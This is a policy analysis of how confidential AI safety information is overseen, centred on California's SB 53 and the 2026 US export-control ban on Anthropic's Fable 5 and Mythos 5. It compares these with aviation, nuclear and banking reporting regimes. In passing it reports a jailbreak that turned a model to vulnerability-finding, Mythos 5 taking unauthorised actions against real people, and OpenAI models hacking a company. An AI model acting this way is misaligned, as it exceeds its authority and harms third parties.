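California's constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits public access to officials' records. In SB 53, they wrote that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' warnings could contain information that might "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This reason weakens once the developer has fixed the problem, as it does when a software flaw is patched, but the records remain exempt from disclosure.

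Politics also shaped what SB 53 requires. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's stricter bill in 2024, Wiener wrote SB 53 as a narrower replacement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions that he and his colleagues made to the bill's opponents. They removed internal-use risk assessments from the documents that developers had to publish, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also narrowed the definitions of some kinds of incident to require actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill, but several business groups still opposed it or wanted more changes. Newsom might also have vetoed a bill that required more disclosure, which would have left Californians without even the published frameworks.

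Confidentiality may also encourage developers to report. A company that can be fined for not reporting needs less encouragement than one that volunteers information, but SB 53's definitions leave it some discretion. A developer deciding whether its model "deceived" anyone may be more willing to report a borderline case if the report will stay confidential. Arnold and Llerena, who want much wider reporting, accept that companies need clear confidentiality rules. They would also let developers combine and anonymise some reports, so that developers who search most thoroughly for problems are not put at a disadvantage for finding them.

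Their main complaint is that information does little good in an agency that cannot act on it. They want states to share internal-use reports with governors, legislators and, where national security is involved, the federal government, and find it "confusing" that some state laws restrict such sharing. They also think the public can contribute. Within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors were asking how secure the test environment had been and how long OpenAI had taken to notice the breach, and most of them would never have seen a confidential report.

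*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, is more sympathetic to SB 53. It describes the law as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while giving government evidence to check them, but it says California still needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

On 18 November Newsom's administration proposed wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wider reporting would give officials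 more information to act on, but the public will have no right to see the additional reports unless legislators also change the Public Records Act exemption.

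## Who can question or overturn a US decision based on secret test results?

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Full access returned on 1 July.

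Lutnick relied on export-control law, which more often restricts goods such as advanced chips, and on evidence that the public could not see. He did not use Executive Order 14409, issued ten days earlier with a promise of voluntary testing.

### The June decisions

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China and keeps them private, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

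Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence for exports that could serve foreign military intelligence. Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). He also threatened criminal charges (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). But the ban covered every foreign national, even though the military intelligence regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries.

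Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen it find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of tasks.

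The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. A model that finds software flaws is valuable to a hostile intelligence service, which would not announce that it had bypassed the safeguards. Officials might therefore have to act before they could prove any harm. Publishing a working jailbreak would also have helped attackers. A senior official said that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). AISI's later finding that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions against real people shows that the model could be dangerous, though not in the way Lutnick described. The government has not published a comparison showing that Anthropic's models were riskier than the competing models it left on sale.

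The ban ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5, writing that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but that Lutnick did not elaborate. Four days later, he dropped the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter to Anthropic's Tom Brown, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed its security concerns.

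The US government never formally banned OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but on 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release the model first to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch.

| Date (2026) | Decision | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
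| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement that day; the press obtained the letter within four days |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | A news report quoting the letter |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Leaks, then OpenAI's announcement |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement | News reports, some quoting the letter |
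| 8 July | The administration clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | A news report |

### What Congress could find out

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and make officials testify under oath. In practice the majority party controls these powers, so an individual member can usually request information but not compel it.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans put twelve questions to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the Act's notice and interagency procedures for emerging technologies, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They requested answers by 26 June and suggested a classified session if necessary.

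At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, testified that the decision had not gone through an interagency review because an "is informed" letter did not require one. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and builds its own models.

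When a member asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. If CAISI assessed the jailbreak, its findings are the obvious thing for a committee to demand, since the White House had told the centre that same month to stop publishing. The public learned more about the procedure than about the evidence from Kessler's testimony.

In a letter dated 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had already objected to the halt in publication (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that CAISI's published research helps American developers and warns businesses away from insecure Chinese models. He asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which left them to decide how much was possible. CAISI was still not publishing in November.

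Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, setting a 30-day deadline (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They accepted that the government had to act, since OpenAI's models had just hacked another company, but asked how a developer could rebut a finding or appeal. They also asked how officials record their informal demands for changes to a model, including when they raise the possibility of export controls. Two days later, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sent the Treasury secretary questions about unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The administration does not have to answer either letter.

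Officials could show a congressional committee the jailbreak and CAISI's assessment of it in a classified briefing, since members of Congress do not need security clearances. The members could then judge whether the evidence justified the ban, but they could not tell voters what they had seen. A single committee might not get all the relevant information, because oversight is divided. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees oversee export controls, the House science and Senate commerce committees oversee CAISI, and the armed services and intelligence committees oversee the NSA.

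Unusually, the export-control law entitles the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction to information the government has obtained under the law. The committee must normally keep a company's confidential submissions secret. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, invoked a statutory power to demand information about AI chip exports to China (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026)). A similar demand about Fable 5 could cover whatever Anthropic submitted to the department, though officials might argue that it doesn't cover their internal memos. This power would not help with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI limited its release without an export-control order.

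### Auditors and inspectors general

The Commerce Department's inspector general covers both CAISI and the export bureau, so could compare what the testers found with what Lutnick did. Inspectors general have a legal right to their department's records and can subpoena documents from companies. They cannot overturn a decision, but they can report to Congress that the evidence did not support it.

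The NSA's inspector general could examine how the agency's director designates covered frontier models. The Executive Office of the President has no inspector general, so there is none for the Office of the National Cyber Director or the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which both helped write the testing framework. The Commerce Department's inspector general could read White House emails in the department's files, but could not search the White House's own files.

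Inspectors general also have less job security than they did. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued. An inspector who thought the evidence against Fable 5 was weak would have reason to fear dismissal for saying so.

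The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president cannot simply dismiss its staff. It can examine most agencies' records and sue if an agency refuses, although the president can keep some intelligence files from it. It usually starts work when a law or committee leaders tell it to. Its audits often take a year or more, far longer than the ban lasted, and are better suited to questions about many decisions, such as whether the department holds all developers to the same standard.

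### When must meetings with companies be open?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups with outside members that an agency sets up or uses for collective advice. The agency generally has to announce the group's meetings, let the public attend, keep minutes and choose a balanced membership. It can close the parts of a meeting that deal with classified information or trade secrets.

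Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials briefed companies on the testing framework on 4 August and told them it would stay unpublished. The Act probably did not apply to the briefing, because officials were giving information, not seeking advice. The companies' earlier edits to the draft did count as advice, but the Act does not cover companies that comment separately. It would be more likely to apply if the same companies met regularly and agreed on joint recommendations.

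Officials can avoid that fairly easily. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington considered an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, which had consulted energy companies. The court held that outsiders count as members of such a body only if they have a vote or a veto. A group of officials can therefore consult Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in private as often as it likes, as long as the officials alone make the decisions.

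### What officials and employees may disclose

A CAISI tester who thought officials had exaggerated the danger of Fable 5 would have some legal protection for saying so. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civilian employees who reasonably believe they are exposing a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They can go to a journalist if the information is unclassified and no statute specifically forbids its release.

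The Supreme Court read that last condition narrowly in 2015, in the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some overnight flights. The Court held that his agency's regulation against disclosing such information did not remove his protection, because only a statute could. Labelling a CAISI report "controlled unclassified information" would therefore not be enough to remove a tester's protection. But the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and developers share much information that could qualify.

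The tester can disclose classified information only through approved channels. These include an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees, and in some cases Congress. NSA employees have a separate and weaker system. They can send an urgent concern to the intelligence committees through an inspector general, but they generally cannot go to court if the agency punishes them for it.

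A developer's staff may know more than any official about how dangerous a model is, but their legal protection depends largely on whom they tell. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an employee give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect an employee who gives them to a newspaper, or one who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 adds protection for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has not broken the law.

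None of this would help an employee with a security clearance who had seen the classified threshold for covered models and wanted to tell the public it was too low. Revealing the threshold could be a crime even if the employee was right.

### Could a court overturn the order?

Anthropic had already sued over a different decision, and the outcome suggests how judges might treat a dispute about test results. In February and March 2026 the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

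In August a federal judge ruled largely for Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied heavily on a claim, which the government later abandoned, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models once the military was using them. The judge wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check" and found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and acted arbitrarily.

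A month later, Anthropic lost in another court when the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under a different supply-chain law, with one judge dissenting (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In April, the same court had declined to intervene early, after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicts that the full court will rehear the case.

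A challenge to the June order would be harder than either of these. Anthropic won several of its claims in California under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law that lets courts set aside arbitrary federal decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that law, including its provisions on judicial review. Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had violated the Constitution or exceeded his powers, but not simply that his evidence was poor.

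There is a serious argument that he exceeded his powers. The government can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. The export bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that access amounts to release because it lets a foreign company copy the model through distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise called it unprecedented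 to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

Yet a judge who agreed with all of this might still rule for the government. Where Congress has closed the ordinary route to court, a company generally has to show that an official went entirely beyond the powers Congress gave and violated a specific prohibition. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football. A court might therefore let an official's plausible but mistaken reading of the word "release" stand.

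The constitutional claims might have a better chance in court. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered on security grounds to sell its wind farms. The court held that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond before losing its property. Anthropic could have argued that the letter denied it the same chance by giving no specifics and taking effect immediately. The government would have answered that the threat was urgent. A judge could have read any classified evidence in private, so secrecy would not have automatically ended the case, but Anthropic might never have seen the evidence it had to rebut.

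Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed a complaint on 23 June asking a court in Washington to throw out the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. To bring a case, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had publicly said that it withdrew the model to comply with the order, so there was little doubt that the order caused the withdrawal. Someone who only wanted to know whether Fable 5 was dangerous would have no such injury and could not sue.

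Lutnick's withdrawal of the order a week later let the government argue that there was nothing left to decide. But in a 2024 case about a man the FBI had taken off the No Fly List after he sued, the Supreme Court ruled that the government must show it will not repeat what it did. That is harder to show because Kessler told Congress in July that the bureau could use the same tools again.

### Can anyone challenge a request?

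The limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to challenge because OpenAI agreed to it. Courts normally review a federal agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences. A request formally has no legal consequences because the company can refuse it.

Courts recognise that a request can be a disguised threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that a New York insurance regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she told one insurer privately that she would be less interested in pursuing its unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that she had violated the First Amendment if this was true, because officials may not coerce a private party into suppressing speech they dislike. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording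 and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

Some of these facts would favour a plaintiff in the GPT-5.6 case. Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit its model, the government had shut down a competitor's model. But nobody has published the request to OpenAI, so the public does not know whether officials mentioned export controls. The *Vullo* ruling also protects speech, and the government could say that it was concerned with hacking tools, not opinions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) notes that it is unsettled whether a model's weights are speech at all. The plaintiff's argument would be stronger if officials had asked OpenAI to change what its model said about politics.

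A customer would also have to meet the test in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they had not shown that the platforms acted on the officials' pressure rather than their own judgement, or that it was likely to happen to them again. OpenAI publicly attributed its limited launch to the government, which would help a customer show what caused the injury. But it opened the model up within two weeks, and the customer would still have to show a real risk of being excluded next time.

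Developers have practical reasons not to sue. Anthropic took about six months to win its California case but negotiated an end to the June order in 18 days, which left it no ban to challenge. It would also need the same officials' goodwill when it released its next model, and a lawsuit could draw customers' attention to the alleged weakness in its safeguards.

OpenAI openly made a similar calculation. It said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). But it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a wider release and would help it agree on a repeatable process with the administration. This is sensible for a company that wants to sell its product, but it means the party with the best evidence and the clearest right to sue may settle before a judge can examine anything, leaving the legal questions open the next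 time.

### Who is liable if a tested model causes harm?

Suppose CAISI tests a model and raises no objection, and a criminal then uses the model to disable a hospital's computers. Injured patients could sue the developer under state law, though they would have to show that the developer was to blame for something a criminal did. The test would not automatically protect the developer. Courts usually treat compliance with official safety standards as evidence that a company took reasonable care, but not as proof. Congress passed a statute that blocks many state claims against makers of medical devices that went through the most rigorous federal approval, but an executive order inviting developers to a voluntary test cannot block such claims.

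The test could count against the developer. If CAISI had reported a serious flaw and the developer had released the model without fixing it, the developer would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But the patients would first have to obtain the finding. A court could order the developer to produce its copy, but the government might intervene and claim that disclosure would reveal state secrets.

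Holding the government responsible would be much harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees, but it exempts discretionary acts, which are choices that involve judgement based on public policy. The closest precedent is *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), about a passenger jet that caught fire in flight. The aviation regulator had certified that type of aircraft without checking that the lavatory waste bin met its fire-safety rules. The Supreme Court held that the exemption covered the regulator's policy of spot-checking manufacturers' work. CAISI's decisions about which risks to test, and for how long, look very similar to that policy.

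The government loses this immunity when an employee skips a mandatory step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving required test data. The Court let the case proceed because officials had no discretion to ignore that requirement. People harmed by a developer's AI could make the same argument if officials had skipped a test that the testing framework required. But they would first need to know about the requirement, and the framework is secret. Vague rules would also make the government harder to sue, because they would leave officials more discretion.

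The Act also bars most claims over negligent misstatements, so a hospital that bought the model because an official had wrongly called it safe would probably have no case against the government. In practice, victims may be able to sue only the developer, even if officials knew about the flaw and influenced when the model was released.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Critics with quite different politics think the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. Adam Conner argues this at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August 2026). He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that officials now decide in secret which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have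 it. He warns of a hypothetical case in which officials name one political party, but not the other, a trusted partner before an election.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, reached much the same conclusion about the executive order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acts arbitrarily and only after a model is on sale. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described an "almost vibes-based system" run by a government that had not hired the experts it needed.

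The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing seems to contradict them. Before 12 June, it was natural to take the disclaimer at face value. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had little interest in regulating the industry, and an essay in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system that lacked a plausible statutory basis.

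But the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under the order's testing provisions, not the powers that Congress has granted in other laws. Lutnick relied on one in export law. No court stopped him during the 18 days the requirement lasted, so the prediction was too optimistic about how quickly judges would act.

Strictly, a licence is permission to do something that would be illegal without it. Anthropic needed one to serve foreign users from 12 June until Lutnick relaxed the rules, whereas OpenAI could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone without one. The voluntary system looks like licensing because of the threat behind it. Asked in July whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Because Kessler enforces export controls, developers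 have good reason to treat a request as a requirement.

The description is fair only for the few large developers whose models the framework seems meant to cover. These developers face much of the pressure of a licensing system but get few of its usual protections, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The best evidence that reviews are voluntary would be a leading developer declining one, releasing its model anyway and suffering no retaliation, but none is publicly known to have tried.

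## How do other fields keep safety reports confidential and remain accountable?

Pilots, nuclear plants, banks, drug companies and intelligence agencies have given overseers sensitive information for decades. Some of these arrangements failed, and official investigators with access to the confidential files worked out why. Because such investigations usually follow disasters, they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

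| Arrangement | Who reports | Who sees the reports | What the public gets | Who checks the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation incidents | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | NASA analysts | A searchable database of anonymous reports | Accident investigators and Congress |
| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer | The aviation regulator and some of the manufacturer's own staff | Little about the design before a crash | Accident investigators, an inspector general and Congress |
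| Nuclear peer review | Plant staff and visiting inspectors | The plant's owner, and the regulator at the plant | The regulator's own inspection reports | Congress and its auditor |
| Banking | Banks | Bank examiners | Usually nothing about a particular bank until it fails | Inspectors general and Congress's auditor |
| Medicines | Drug companies | Drug reviewers | The reviews and, in Europe, many of the clinical reports | Outside researchers, legislators and courts |
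| Intelligence | The agencies | Judges and inspectors with access to secrets | Annual reports and some redacted rulings | Legislators, other courts and inspectors general |

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early towards Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but not its competitors'. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

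The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) read each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter, send back the strip with their name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original report.

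The FAA waives any fine or suspension for an accidental violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years. The agency may still record the violation. The FAA's *Business Rules* bar it from using the reports in enforcement, except those about crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the Justice Department or to accident investigators.

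By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports and NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA cannot order such changes. According to NASA (2016), the FAA pays for most of the system, but NASA funds the director's post to protect the system's independence.

Fewer than 20% of reports reach the public database, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against using them for statistics. If reports about tired crews doubled, it could be because more crews were tired or just because crews were more willing to report. The number of reports is therefore good evidence that pilots trust the system but weak evidence that it has prevented accidents.

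Confidential reporting did not prevent the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. In November 2018, soon after the first crash, a captain complained through the reporting system that the aircraft's flight manual was badly inadequate. The MAX kept flying until the second crash in March 2019.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 with the help of Boeing employees authorised to do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA had relied on this kind of delegation for decades because it lets a regulator use the engineers who know the design best.

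The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) found that Boeing had concealed internal test data in which a pilot judged an MCAS failure "catastrophic", according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, whereas Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would need about four. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without submitting certification documents to the FAA that explained the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

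The authorised employees were supposed to oversee Boeing from the inside on the FAA's behalf, but in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA also failed to act on what it did know, which fuller disclosure by Boeing would not have corrected. Its managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

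WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but its main finding has support from outside the committee. An international panel of regulators also concluded that the FAA had never assessed MCAS as a complete system. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury acquitted the only one charged.

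The FAA had the legal power to demand Boeing's data and to refuse the certificate, but it did not know what to ask for. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and penalising managers who pressure employees working on the FAA's behalf.

### Private grades for nuclear plants

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still conducts its own inspections and publishes the results.

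In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling. It reported that a team of about 20, many of them borrowed from other utilities, inspected each site every two years, and INPO then graded the site from one (best) to five. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had received a four had to explain why at the meeting.

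The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), NRC inspectors can also read INPO's evaluations at the plant, and the NRC publishes minutes of its coordination meetings with INPO. The public does not see the evaluations or the grades INPO gives plants. INPO's reports were the subject of the *Critical Mass* ruling on volunteered information, and the NRC (2019) told a later requester that it had withheld in full the INPO records it could find.

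Fairly good evidence indicates that secrecy made these evaluations franker. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, write that INPO at first circulated its reports throughout the industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees read dozens of them and found the language oddly restrained, because chief executives were nervous about who else might read it. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner. INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, said this led to more candid discussion. Ellis had an interest in defending the system, but Rees's reading of the early reports supports him.

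INPO's best-known success was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where it criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding operators asleep on duty. A panel of industry executives later persuaded the owner's board to retire its top managers. Taylor and Wolak treat this as proof that INPO can enforce its recommendations, but they do not mention the shutdown, which gave the board strong reasons to listen to INPO.

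American nuclear plants became more reliable after Three Mile Island. A peer-reviewed study from 1996, which Taylor and Wolak cite, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants that had performed worst. But the NRC tightened its oversight in the same years, so nobody knows how much of the improvement INPO caused.

INPO's private warnings have sometimes replaced public ones. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. One problem was a type of relief valve that had been set incorrectly at three plants. Much of the information was still public, because plants must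 report significant events to the NRC, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought other plants might be at risk. GAO told the NRC to issue its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. The 2007 memorandum only partly follows this advice, since it allows an INPO warning to influence the decision but not to be the sole reason for not issuing a notice.

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither private peer review nor public inspection had caught the problem in time. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had closed its office for analysing operating experience three years earlier, which left fewer people to study the reports it collected. The NRC investigated itself in public. Its task force made 51 recommendations,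 and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

The public part of this system is shrinking. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) announces a 38% cut in routine inspection hours and fewer written findings about minor problems. The regulator justifies this by citing 25 years of safe operation. By 2028, the NRC will also stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' security and will watch drills run by the owners instead (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026)).

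Two of the commissioners who approved the inspection cuts had reservations. Crowell warned in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that some deficiencies that used to appear in inspection reports will now appear only in a plant's own records. He added that INPO should not replace independent oversight. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, expected greater reliance on the plants and wanted the NRC to review its agreement with INPO. The commission ordered that review, but it will take place only after an assessment due in December 2028.

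### What a bank's failure made public

Bank examiners can inspect nearly everything in a bank, and most of what they write is "confidential supervisory information". It belongs to the regulator, so the bank may not publish even a good rating. The main reason for this confidentiality is that news of a bad rating could start a bank run and cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent.

Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to inspector general findings quoted by beSpacific. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with more than two dozen confidential documents, including examination results and warnings to the bank. The Federal Reserve said the public interest in releasing the documents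 outweighed the need for confidentiality.

The review disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had therefore found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them. This failure differed from the FAA's because the Federal Reserve had plenty of information.

The Federal Reserve chose which documents to release and called the review a self-assessment. Its inspector general, who must by law investigate any bank failure that costs the insurance fund a large sum, provided a more independent check. Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), published in September, made recommendations on how examiners should judge future risks. Both reviews came too late to help depositors or investors who might have acted on the warnings a year earlier. Publishing the warnings then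 might have forced the bank to improve or started the run sooner, and there is no way to know which.

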